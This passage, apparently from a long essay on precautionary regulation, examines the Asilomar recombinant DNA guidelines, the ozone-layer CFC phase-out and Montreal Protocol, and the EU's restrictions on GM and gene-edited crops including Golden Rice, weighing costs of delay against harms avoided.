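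Talbot, who was an NIH official, thinks the biggest change was a procedure for making further changes. Anyone could propose a revision. The NIH published it at least 30 days before an open meeting, the committee voted, and an official made the final decision. The NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months, and by January 1980 it had placed nearly all experiments at the lowest level of concern. According to Distillations, the guidelines stopped being mandatory in 1981, but Talbot wrote two years later that they still bound institutions with NIH funding. By 2015, according to Grace, the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

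### Deferred work, scarce laboratories and 16 bills

The moratorium delayed some research by a few months. David Baltimore, a virologist who had signed the letter, set aside experiments on polio, and other scientists stopped building new plasmids. The later rules held research back longer, because nobody relaxed them substantially until almost four years after Asilomar.

Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biologist, felt the effect of the rules on recombinant DNA in 1978, when his team wanted to make human insulin in bacteria. Diabetics already had insulin, but it was expensive and hard to obtain. The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978) reports that the team went to England because the rules at home were stricter. They worked at Porton Down, a centre for research on germ warfare. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*,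 Gilbert describes a laboratory that the staff could sterilise completely if an alarm went off.

The team had one month and could make only one attempt. Gilbert explains in the DNA Learning Center's *Cloning the human insulin gene, Walter Gilbert* that they planned to copy genetic material from an insulin-producing human tumour and find the right piece by matching it to a rat insulin gene. But dried rat DNA on their equipment contaminated the human material, and they ended up with the rat insulin gene, which they had already cloned. This ordinary laboratory accident could also have happened at Harvard, but there they could have cleaned the glassware and tried again. They made the trip because of the guidelines, although the centre's summary attributes it to the moratorium, which had ended three years earlier.

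Genentech, a small company Boyer had co-founded, made human insulin in bacteria in August 1978. It used genes that chemists had built from scratch, and Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin* says that Harvard's cloned genes faced more legal restrictions. It was reasonable to treat them differently, because a synthetic gene contains only the sequence its makers chose, while DNA from human tissue might have included an unnoticed virus. The rules may well have helped decide who won the race, but they probably didn't delay human insulin for patients by much. By 1982 the drug company Eli Lilly was ready to begin production.

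Scientists also had to spend much of their time on politics. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA and heard more than 100 witnesses. Under one proposal, people who broke the NIH guidelines could have faced fines of up to $50,000 and prison. Another, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have created a national commission with a nonscientist majority to license laboratories. Berg travelled the country arguing against such measures and told a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". No bill reached a vote of the full House or Senate, but some states and towns passed their own laws, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, which did so after long public hearings.

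The field still advanced quickly. Between 1977 and 1980, researchers used the technique to discover that animal genes contain long interruptions, and they got bacteria to produce growth hormone and interferon as well as insulin. By January 1980 the NIH was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects. That October, Genentech's shares doubled in value as soon as they went on sale. This progress doesn't show how much faster the work would have gone without restrictions, but it makes a very large loss unlikely. The cost of acting, C in the threshold rule, was therefore small enough that even a modest chance of a cancer epidemic could have justified a short pause.

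### The signatories look back

Watson was the first to change sides. At a meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973, a Yale scientist suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable if the work led to control of cancer. Watson replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the research. At Asilomar two years later, he called for the pause to end without detailed restrictions, and Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, demanded to know what had changed in six months. By 1977 Watson was calling the affair "hopelessly overblown" and comparing it to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s.

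Boyer and Cohen also criticized the conference, in interviews that Grace quotes. Boyer calls it a nightmare, and Cohen says that people who disagreed were afraid to say so. If Cohen is right, the near-unanimous vote is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks.

Berg wavered about having spoken out. On television in March 1977, Berg said it had been right at the time but wouldn't say whether it would be right to do it again. In February 1978, Berg drafted a new letter saying that experience had "strikingly altered our assessment" of the risks. It went unpublished because Kennedy had withdrawn support from the licensing bill and the danger of legislation had faded. In old age Berg was proud of Asilomar but admitted that the organisers had bungled things. Baltimore has been more definite, and believes that things would have been much worse if the scientists had not acted.

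Watson and Baltimore disagree about what would have happened if nobody had signed the letter, and Baltimore's view is more plausible, though nobody can prove it. Watson thinks the scientists frightened the public for nothing. But Pollack had objected three years before the letter, other scientists had published warnings in 1973, and a *New York Times* reporter was already working on the story. The public would probably have heard about tumour viruses and gut bacteria anyway, and might have heard that the scientists had carried on regardless.

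The absence of harm doesn't settle the argument either. Precautions against a 5% risk should turn out to be unnecessary 19 times out of 20. The signatories made a mistake only if they should have known in 1974 that the risk was negligible, and Grace found that experts disagree about this. Biologists knew that mutant laboratory bacteria tend to be weak, but had not yet learned that bacteria in nature take up foreign DNA all the time, which makes the laboratory versions much less novel.

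### A speculative risk close at hand

To judge whether Asilomar was a good precedent for preparing for advanced AI, Grace asked how speculative the danger was and how far in advance the scientists had acted. MIRI warned that nobody had independently checked her report's conclusions.

The danger was speculative, since nobody had seen a case of it, but it was specific. People could name the virus, the bacterium and the experiment, and they had the equipment to carry it out.

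The action was early only in that it came before any harm. The signatories were responding to experiments people wanted to do that year. Baltimore told Grace that the participants at Asilomar spent little time on dangers more than five years away, and the organisers kept germ warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda. This made their task much easier than Collingridge's dilemma suggests. The technology already existed, so they could study it under containment and find out within a few years whether they had been wrong.

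Grace also asks whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. Suppose a dangerous organism would escape about once a month, and better laboratory practice halves the chance. The precautions would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but if the organism would destroy civilisation, they would only delay this by about a month. In the threshold rule, e (the share of the harm that early action prevents) would be close to zero in the second case. The weakened bacteria also turned out to be hardier than their designers believed. The Asilomar precautions imposed little burden and would probably have helped with moderate accidents, but it is much less certain that they would have prevented a catastrophe.

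### Why the rules could change

The Asilomar organisers had said from the start that the limits should change with the evidence, but this would have made little difference if no new evidence had come in. Most experiments could continue under containment, so every laboratory that followed the rules also added to the evidence that justified loosening them. A complete ban would have prevented the 250 studies and left the same gap in the evidence as the blocked geoengineering experiments.

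The NIH had also written the guidelines and could amend them without asking Congress. It wanted the research to succeed, as did most of its scientific advisers. This made the guidelines unlikely to become entrenched, but it also meant that people with a stake in the work were judging its safety. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Even Pollack, Grace reports, has said he would probably have explained the danger away if his own work had been at stake. The outside members whom the NIH added in 1978 partly addressed this problem.

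Opposition also weakened. Berg thought people lost interest in a ban once they could see commercial products coming. In a passage quoted in Asimov's *The Biorisk Question*, he also credited the speed of the original decision, which scientists reached before a permanent opposition had formed, even though it visibly set back their own work. He doubted the same approach would work for later technologies, which involve money and moral conflict from the start.

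The rules could easily have become harder to change. According to Distillations, a California legislator proposed a bill that would have permanently adopted guidelines at least as strict as the NIH's. If it had passed in that form, scientists in the state, including Berg, would have needed a new law to get the relief that the NIH granted everyone else in December 1978.

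## The ozone layer and limits set on a hypothesis

Officials loosened the rules on recombinant DNA as evidence came in, whereas governments tightened those on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The United States restricted these chemicals in 1978 based on a theory, and over the next 14 years it joined other countries in turning the limits into an almost complete ban.

CFCs are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that don't burn. They replaced refrigerants that had poisoned people. Factories also used them to blow foam, clean electronics and propel sprays. By 1968 manufacturers were selling 2.3 billion CFC aerosol cans a year, according to Visionlearning's teaching module *Scientific Research*.

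### The 1974 hypothesis

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know where CFCs went after people released them. Other scientists had found the gases throughout the lower atmosphere, in amounts roughly equal to everything industry had ever made, so almost nothing was destroying them. CFCs barely dissolve in water, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere can't break them apart. Molina and Rowland calculated that the gases would last 40 to 150 years and drift into the stratosphere. There, 20 to 40 kilometres above the ground, higher-energy ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms.

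The chlorine would then attack ozone, a form of oxygen that absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule. The second removes a loose oxygen atom that might have formed new ozone and frees the chlorine to start again, so one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

Nobody had observed any of this in the stratosphere or measured a loss of ozone. Molina and Rowland took their reaction rates from laboratory work and used a simple model to estimate how fast the gases would rise. Scientists knew almost nothing about reactions on the surfaces of particles, so Molina and Rowland left them out, an omission that turned out to matter a great deal.

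If the theory was right, waiting for proof would allow lasting damage. When a gas has a lifetime of 100 years, about 61% of it is still in the air 50 years after emissions stop. CFCs also take years to reach the stratosphere, so even if emissions stopped when damage first became visible, the damage would get worse before it got better. In Arrow and Fisher's argument, this kind of irreversible build-up gives early restraint extra value.

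### From the aerosol ban to the Antarctic hole

In 1978 American regulators banned CFCs as propellants in most aerosols. By then scientists had detected CFCs and chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere, as the theory of ozone depletion predicted, but had not detected any loss of ozone. The ban would have done little harm even if the theory had been wrong, because many shoppers had already stopped buying the sprays, manufacturers could switch to cheap hydrocarbon propellants or pumps, and regulators exempted essential products such as asthma inhalers.

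The ban also achieved only part of what would be needed if the theory was correct. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, and most of the world continued to use them in aerosols. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it was considering further rules but did not follow through for years.

One reason was that the danger seemed to be shrinking. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if emissions continued at about the same rate. Its central estimate rose from about 7% in 1976 to 16.5% in 1979. As chemists remeasured the reaction rates, the academy lowered its estimate to between 5% and 9% in 1982, and to between 2% and 4% in 1984. DuPont, the largest producer, had meanwhile wound down its search for substitutes.

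In May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had been falling by more than a third each spring. None of the models had predicted anything like it. The academy's estimates had all relied on the same incomplete chemistry, so their agreement that the loss would be small did not rule out a large one.

The missing part was the reactions on cloud particles. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, explains that a ring of winds around Antarctica traps very cold air each winter, and clouds form in that air. Reactions on the cloud particles release chlorine from harmless compounds, and when sunlight returns in spring, the chlorine destroys ozone very quickly.

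When diplomats signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, nobody had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others suspected the solar cycle or a change in air currents. A team was flying research aircraft into the hole from southern Chile that same month. It found that chlorine monoxide rose sharply just where ozone dropped, but announced this two weeks after the signing. In March 1988 an international panel also reported smaller ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere, and DuPont promised within days to stop making CFCs.

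| Date | Decision | What scientists had observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | The US bans most CFC aerosols | CFCs and chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere, but no ozone loss |
| 1987 | Countries agree to halve CFC production and use by 1998 | A deep Antarctic loss whose cause was in dispute |
| 1990 | Countries agree to end CFC production by 2000 | Chlorine as the cause of the hole, and smaller losses in the north |
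| 1992 | Rich countries bring the date forward to the end of 1995 | Further losses outside Antarctica |

The aerosol ban was a case of pure precaution, but the 1987 ozone treaty, which people often cite as one, was a mixed case. Negotiators mostly worked from the older theory of slow global loss and set the ozone hole aside because nobody could explain it, though it is hard to believe that the hole had no effect on them or their governments.

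Most of the ozone layer's protection came from the later decisions, which rested on observation. Molina and Rowland had estimated that steady emissions at the 1972 rate would eventually raise CFC concentrations to 10 to 30 times their level at the time. At half that rate, concentrations would still reach 5 to 15 times that level, so the cuts agreed in 1987 would have slowed the damage without stopping it.

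Even the last step involved a failed forecast. In February 1992, NASA scientists told a press conference to expect severe ozone loss over North America that winter. The Senate then voted unanimously to urge President George H. W. Bush to speed up the phase-out, according to *The High Cost of Cool*, Lieberman's hostile study for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute. The severe loss didn't come. The case for the phase-out didn't depend on that one winter, but critics could now cite the episode.

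### How the treaty works

The Montreal Protocol originally required countries to freeze their CFC use at the 1986 level from 1989, then cut it by 20% by 1993 and by 50% by 1998. The limits applied to a total weighted by each compound's power to destroy ozone, so a country could start by cutting whichever compounds were easiest to give up.

The drafters expected the timetable to be wrong and included a way to correct it. Panels of scientists and of technical and economic experts review the evidence at least every four years. According to WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026), the scientific panel also brings new problems to the members' regular meetings. Members can then adjust the schedule for any chemical already listed, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote. An adjustment binds every member about six months later, including those who voted against it, and no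 parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical is slower because it needs an amendment that countries ratify one by one.

This procedure resembles the one the NIH adopted for recombinant DNA in 1978. The treaty had no criterion for lifting its controls, so regular review was the main protection against a mistaken phase-out.

Exemptions allow some production to continue after a phase-out date. To qualify, a use must be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and have no feasible alternative. A few old uses have continued without these exemptions. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) lists halon 1301, a fire suppressant that destroys ozone, among that meeting's topics because airlines still rely on it.

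The treaty also had to keep production from moving to countries that had not joined. Members agreed to stop buying CFCs, and later certain products containing them, from those countries. A country that hoped to profit by refusing to join would therefore lose most of its customers.

Poorer countries had used few CFCs and objected to paying for a problem they hadn't caused. They received ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer countries set up the Multilateral Fund to pay for their switch away from CFCs. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, of which $335 million was unspent money from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil's HVACR sector* (2026) reports that the treaty's experts had estimated the need at $1.28 billion to $1.75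 billion.

Every country has now joined, and the secretariat says members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

### Forecast and actual costs

Critics expected the phase-out to be very expensive. Before production ended, the Competitive Enterprise Institute forecast that it would cost American users of refrigeration and air conditioning between $44.5 billion and $99.4 billion over ten years.

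Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, used market prices to test earlier forecasts of the marginal cost of cutting CFCs in the United States, meaning the cost of cutting the last and hardest kilogram. The forecasts came from studies done around the time of the 1987 treaty. When a government limits supply, the price rises until enough users find it cheaper to switch. If the price has risen by $2 a kilogram, the last user to switch probably spent about $2 for each kilogram avoided. Hammitt found that the early forecasts were much too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most important compounds.

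Forecasters had mostly counted the substitutes they knew about. Once the limits were certain, companies had a reason to look for others. Electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards with water, or change the soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. Repair shops began to recover refrigerant they used to let escape. Chemical companies invested in substitutes because the treaty guaranteed a market and prevented rivals from undercutting them with CFCs.

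Governments still can't always discount such forecasts. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared forecast and actual costs for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecasts were too high for 12 rules and too low for 6. Often the total cost was lower than forecast because the rule had cut less pollution than planned, so it also did less good. That explanation doesn't fit CFCs, because production for ordinary uses did end.

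Prices also leave out some burdens on users, such as having to convert an old car's air conditioner or run a less efficient refrigerator. Lieberman, in *Doomsday Déjà vu*, written more than a decade after the treaty, argues that the costs were still substantial and that ozone loss had been a far smaller threat than people were told. The costs may well have been substantial for some users, but the claim about the threat is hard to accept, because the damage stayed limited partly as a result of the treaty.

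### The harm avoided and the state of the ozone layer

Estimates of the harm avoided come from models of a world without the treaty. In one NASA-led simulation from 2009, CFC emissions grew by 3% a year and two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. The EPA has estimated that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

These figures overstate what early action achieved. They are based on a comparison with a world in which nobody acted as the ozone disappeared, but the Antarctic hole would have alarmed governments even without the aerosol ban. A better comparison would be with a world in which governments acted five or ten years later. The ozone loss in that world would be much smaller than two-thirds, though it would last for decades because CFCs stay in the atmosphere that long.

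Recovery is slow for the same reason. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency (WMO), reports that the 2022 assessment projected a return to 1980 ozone levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. WMO and the UN's environment programme have since issued the executive summary of their 2026 assessment, and the full text is due at the end of the year.

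The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong ring of polar winds, and says the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much ozone-destroying chemical as it did in 2000.

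The treaty's limits were too loose in exempting CFCs and similar compounds that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, and this exemption is the clearest threat to the timetable. Members had assumed that only 0.5% of these compounds would leak and that this use would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the leakage at about 3.6% and reports that the use is growing. If it continues, recovery outside the polar regions could come about seven years later.

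### Substitutes that warm the climate

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase down HFCs, which should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

Only part of the warming from HFCs should be counted as a harm of protecting the ozone layer, because the CFCs they replaced also trap heat, and most of them trap more. A kilogram of HFC-134a, the usual replacement in car air conditioners, has roughly an eighth of the warming effect of a kilogram of CFC-12 over a century. IISD, a sustainable development institute, reports an estimate that the treaty's original measures will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050. Switching to HFCs caused less warming than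 continuing to use CFCs would have, but more than was necessary.

### Asthma inhalers

Patients were among those who paid for the phase-out. Albuterol, a drug that opens the airways during an asthma attack, came in inhalers that used CFCs as the propellant. Both the aerosol ban and the treaty had exempted inhalers, but the exemption lost its main justification once companies had developed inhalers with an HFC propellant. In 2005 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that the exemption would end, and no company could sell a CFC albuterol inhaler after 31 December 2008.

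The old inhalers were available as cheap generics, but the new ones were sold only under brand names. The FDA did not approve the first generic with the new propellant until 2020.

In 2015, Anupam Jena, a doctor at Harvard Medical School, and three colleagues studied how the ban on CFC inhalers had affected privately insured patients with asthma. They used records of nearly 150,000 patients to compare spending, inhaler use and medical visits before and after the ban, RAPS's *FDA Ban on CFCs in Asthma Inhalers Raised Costs* reports. The average amount a patient paid per prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25 just after the ban, according to HealthDay's *Chlorofluorocarbon Ban Tied to Sharp Rise in Inhaler Cost* (2015). Patients used slightly less albuterol, but the researchers found no apparent effect on hospital stays, emergency visits or outpatient visits, The Hospitalist's *Ban made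 inhalers 'expensive,' 'unaffordable'* reports. One of the researchers thought most people simply paid the extra cost.

That is fairly reassuring about insured patients, but we can learn little from it about the people most likely to go without an inhaler. Uninsured patients pay the whole price. OINDPnews' *JAMA Internal Medicine articles on the impact of the CFC to HFA* (2015) reports that the editors of *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which published the study, put the rise at about $13 to more than $50. Jena's team had no data on uninsured patients and called for research on them.

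Patients didn't necessarily have to bear the full price increase. *Impact of Copayment Changes on Children's Albuterol Inhaler Use and Costs* compared children in four health plans. Two began charging families the higher fee for a branded drug, while the other two kept charging the generic fee.

### Was the inhaler rule overreach?

The environmental gain was small, since inhalers used a tiny fraction of the CFCs the world had once produced. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* editors called the ecological benefit unclear and the benefit to drug companies undeniable. A rough calculation supports them. An inhaler held less than 20 grams of propellant, so a $37 price rise comes to more than $1,800 per kilogram of CFC avoided. The 1995 federal tax on CFCs, meant to discourage their use, was about $12 a kilogram. Much of the $1,800 was extra profit for manufacturers, so society as a whole lost less than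 that, but patients and insurers still had to pay it.

The best defence of the rule is that many small exemptions add up. The treaty allowed essential uses only where there was no feasible alternative, and by 2005 there was one. A rich country that kept its exemption to save money would have been in a weak position to ask poorer countries to close their CFC factories. The leakage from chemical plants also shows that an exemption can do more damage than expected.

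These are good reasons to end the exemption, but not to end it before patients had a generic to switch to. The FDA could have tied the end date to the arrival of a generic, which would have meant a few more years of very small emissions. The rule failed Steel's test of efficiency, because a cheaper measure would have protected the ozone layer almost as well. The rule's timing was overreach, though a delay with no final date would have given the makers of CFC inhalers a reason to delay competitors.

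But the rule is weak evidence against acting early. In 1978, when regulators had only a theory to go on, they exempted inhalers. The FDA withdrew them 30 years later, when the science was settled, and the harm to patients came from a drug market in which one safe product could replace another at several times the price. In July 2026 the treaty's members were discussing inhalers with propellants that warm the climate less. If regulators withdraw the current inhalers before the new ones have generic versions, patients will pay for a second switch.

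## Genetically modified crops, lost benefits and lasting restrictions

Officials revised the early limits on recombinant DNA and CFCs as evidence came in. The European Union's limits on genetically modified (GM) crops have been much harder to change. A GM crop carries genes that scientists added or altered in a laboratory, often so that the plant survives a weedkiller or makes its own insecticide. The EU approved no new GM crops for about six years, and some national bans lasted longer. A law that loosens the rules for certain gene-edited plants won't apply until July 2028.

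### Europe's halt on approvals

People worried that GM food might cause allergies or other illness, and that the crops might harm wildlife or pass their genes to weeds. Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999) reports that several food scares had already shaken public confidence. In June 1999 The Independent reported that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had put new applications on hold after research suggested that GM crops might endanger a species of butterfly.

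According to BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999), the EU had approved no GM crop since April 1998. In June 1999 its environment ministers rejected a formal moratorium, but too few would vote for new products for any to be approved. Germany's minister, Jürgen Trittin, called the result "a de facto moratorium" and admitted that ministers could not legally call it one. A British minister told Parliament that the government opposed the halt and doubted its legal justification (Hansard, 1999).

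Because the ministers had not adopted a moratorium, they never agreed on what would end it. Twelve of the 15 governments instead signed one of two declarations, which EU.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999) reproduces:

- **Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg** would block new authorisations until the EU adopted rules for labelling and tracing GM products.
- **Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden** would authorise nothing until someone demonstrated that it had no adverse effect on health or the environment.

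Officials could meet the first condition by passing a law, but nobody could fully meet the second, because a study can only rule out harms large enough for it to detect.

In December 2000 the EU agreed on a new approval procedure. Margot Wallström, the environment commissioner, had expected the halt to end that year, but governments wanted further laws first, according to GMWatch's *EU says GMO "ban" to stay until at least mid-2001*, a news report on a campaign group's site. The EU adopted the labelling and tracing rules that the first five governments had asked for in 2003, and resumed approvals in 2004. By then the governments were also under pressure from the United States, Canada and Argentina, which had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

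In September 2006, the WTO panel found that the EU had applied a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, which the EU had denied, and had unduly delayed decisions on 24 of the 27 products in dispute. The panel also found that the national bans on GM products were not based on proper risk assessments, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a case summary from the American government's trade office. ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* notes that the panel did not decide whether GM products were safe or whether the EU's approval law was legal.

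Five countries had imposed those bans between 1997 and 2000, mostly on types of maize and rapeseed that the EU had already approved. In June 2005 the Commission asked ministers to lift them. Ministers rejected all eight proposals, the first time a qualified majority had opposed the Commission on GM products, according to the European Commission's *GMOs* (2005). GMWatch's *EU ministers uphold sovereign right to ban GMOs* (2005) puts the majority at 22 countries.

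According to the WTO (2010), the EU had authorised 34 GM products between the start of the panel and December 2010, though the United States complained that the EU had approved none since August. Most of these authorisations allowed imports for food and animal feed, not planting in Europe. In 2015 the EU allowed its members to ban planting of an approved crop for reasons other than safety, such as farming policy, and more than half of them did so.

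### How a temporary restriction becomes permanent

The demand for proof that a crop has no adverse effects tends to grow as research accumulates, because each study suggests something else to test. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) gives the example of marker genes. Breeders often add a gene for antibiotic resistance so they can tell which cells have taken up the new DNA. Regulators prefer breeders to remove this gene afterwards, which takes a lot of time and effort, although many studies have found that the marker genes in use do not harm consumers or the environment.

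The two economists also have an explanation for why new objections so often appear just before a decision. Suppose a government fears that approving a crop will cause some irreversible cost. Let q be the chance that the fear turns out to be unfounded, 1/h the number of years the government expects to wait for an answer, and μ the discount rate. When the government decides whether to approve the crop now, each dollar of the feared cost should count as

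(μ + h) / (μ + (1 − q)h)

dollars. With a discount rate of 3% and an even chance that the fear is unfounded, the weight is about 1.63 if the answer is ten years away and 1.89 if it is two years away. A short wait gives up less, so the same doubt becomes a better reason to wait. Opponents therefore gain most by raising a new doubt when approval is close, and if the government gives way they can do it again. A series of short delays, each of them reasonable, can add up to decades.

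Some people also benefit from the restriction. Wesseler and Zilberman cite an argument that opposing GM crops has been a successful way for environmental groups to raise money, and note that businesses invested in older methods lobby against innovations that threaten them. Organic farmers can charge more for food free of GM ingredients. These people may all be honest, and biotech companies have their own interests too.

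The farmers and consumers who lose out because of the restriction seldom know it, so few lobby for change. Korzekwa argues that officials also have little reason to push for change, since the public rarely blames them for delay.

A long-lasting restriction isn't necessarily entrenched, since its original reason may still be good. Wesseler and Zilberman report that extensive reviews have found no support for the claim that GM crops damage human health, so that reason for the European restrictions is now much weaker. Other reasons, such as dislike of weedkillers or large seed companies, have not weakened, and safety studies could not settle them. The European restrictions reflect both entrenchment and a continuing disagreement about farming, and anyone deciding on a pause has to allow for both.

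### The EU's law on gene-edited plants

Gene editing lets breeders change a plant's own DNA at a chosen spot, and can produce plants that ordinary breeding might also have produced. CRISPR, the best-known tool, dates from 2012. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants from the new methods fall under the EU's 2001 GM law, which predates them. A breeder who made a small change with CRISPR then faced the same procedure as one who added a gene from a bacterium. This was overreach, because the law sorted plants by breeding method even where the risk was no different.

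The EU adopted a law on 17 June 2026 that covers both targeted changes to a plant's own DNA and the addition of genes from plants it could naturally breed with. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) sets out two categories.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants covered | A limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced | More extensive or complex changes |
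| Before sale | Officials verify that the plant qualifies | Full GM risk assessment and authorisation |
| Labelling | Seed bags, plus a public database | Full labelling and tracing |
| Organic farming | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Plants that tolerate weedkillers or make a known insecticide can't enter category 1, however small the genetic change. Governments may still ban the planting of category 2 crops. The ban on category 1 plants in organic farming is harder to justify on safety grounds, since the law treats them as equivalent to conventional plants, but organic farming has always excluded things for reasons other than safety. The Commission must report on what organic producers and consumers think of the ban, so it will at least have to look at the ban again. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, point out that the EU still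 has no such route for edited farm animals and microorganisms.

The old rules remain in force until the new law applies from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. That date is ten years after the court ruling. The NIH, which could amend its own guidelines, took two and a half years to relax the rules on recombinant DNA.

### Golden Rice and the life-years lost

The reform doesn't cover Golden Rice, the GM crop whose delay has caused the most anger. Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the human body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in their grain. Scientists added two genes so that the grain makes it too, and had a prototype by 1999. Conventional breeding couldn't have done this, so Golden Rice still falls under the EU's older rules and similar ones elsewhere. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within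 a year of losing their sight.

Wesseler and Zilberman estimated what India lost between 2002 and 2012 by not having the rice.

1. They began with the harm that vitamin A deficiency does in India, which an earlier study put at about 2.3 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) a year. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The deficiency kills about 71,600 Indian children a year.
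2. They assumed that farmers could have started planting in 2002 and that adoption would have risen along an S-shaped curve to a ceiling. They used the earlier study's pessimistic scenario, in which the rice saves about 204,000 life-years a year, or roughly 9% of the total harm.
3. They discounted future life-years by 3% a year, so that later ones count for less. On that basis, a programme that started in 2002 would save 5.57 million life-years over all future years, and one that started in 2012 would save 4.14 million.
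4. The difference, about 1.42 million life-years, is the loss from a ten-year delay. Without discounting it is 2.04 million.

If each life-year is valued at $500, the delay in introducing Golden Rice cost India $707 million, while introducing and maintaining the rice would have cost about $20 million. Wesseler and Zilberman describe the 1.42 million life-years as a loss over the past decade. But if adoption is gradual, a late start means that fewer people would also eat the rice for some years after 2012, so part of the loss would come later.

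Wesseler and Zilberman then asked how much harm the Indian government must have feared to make waiting worthwhile. In their model, introducing the rice at once is worth $2.76 billion minus the feared harm. Waiting is worth $1.07 billion, if finding out whether the harm is real takes ten years on average and has an even chance of dispelling the fear. So waiting is better only if the government fears a harm of more than about $1.7 billion. They treat this figure as a measure of the opposition's power, but that interpretation holds only if India had a rice it could have approved, because a government with nothing to approve would have waited even if it feared no harm.

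### Whether the rice was ready

Glenn Stone, an anthropologist, and Dominic Glover, a rice researcher, studied Golden Rice in the Philippines, where the leading breeding work was based. They found little evidence that activists were to blame for the delay. In the World Economic Forum's *What's stopping genetically modified golden rice from feeding the world?* (2016), Stone says that the rice had not succeeded in test plots and that nobody had submitted it for approval. The first seeds reached the Philippines in 2001 in a type of rice that farmers there don't grow, so breeders had to cross the new genes into local varieties. More than 14 years later, their best versions still produced less grain than the same varieties without the added genes.

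Stone and Glover also doubted that the rice would do as much good as its supporters expected. The share of Filipino children with vitamin A deficiency fell from 40.1% in 2003 to 15.2% in 2008, while the country ran supplement, food fortification and nutrition programmes. The body needs fat to absorb beta-carotene, and the main feeding trial had tested the rice on children who ate balanced meals. After surveying and interviewing more than 115 farmers, Stone saw no clear way for the rice to reach poor children even once it was approved, according to WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020).

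Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, reply that the 2002 date came from experienced breeders and that regulation itself slowed the breeding. Regulators approve each "event", a single insertion of the new genes into the plant's DNA. Seeking approval for many events at once would have been very expensive, so breeders worked on them one after another and lost years when one failed. Wesseler and Zilberman add that their estimate concerned India, where the deficiency was worse and domestic opposition kept the rice from being considered at all.

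Stone and Glover give strong evidence that in 2016 the leading programme had no finished variety for activists or regulators to hold back. Their evidence can't show how soon breeders would have had one under lighter rules, and the argument about events is a plausible reason to think it would have been sooner. But that argument doesn't support the 2002 date, which was a hope from before the breeders ran into trouble with yields. If breeders would have had a good variety by 2007 under lighter rules, the undiscounted loss up to 2012 falls to about 1 million life-years, and if they would have needed until 2012 anyway, it falls to zero. The yearly figure of 204,000 life-years is more useful than the total, because it is a reasonable guess at what India loses with each year of delay once a working rice exists and families are willing to eat it.

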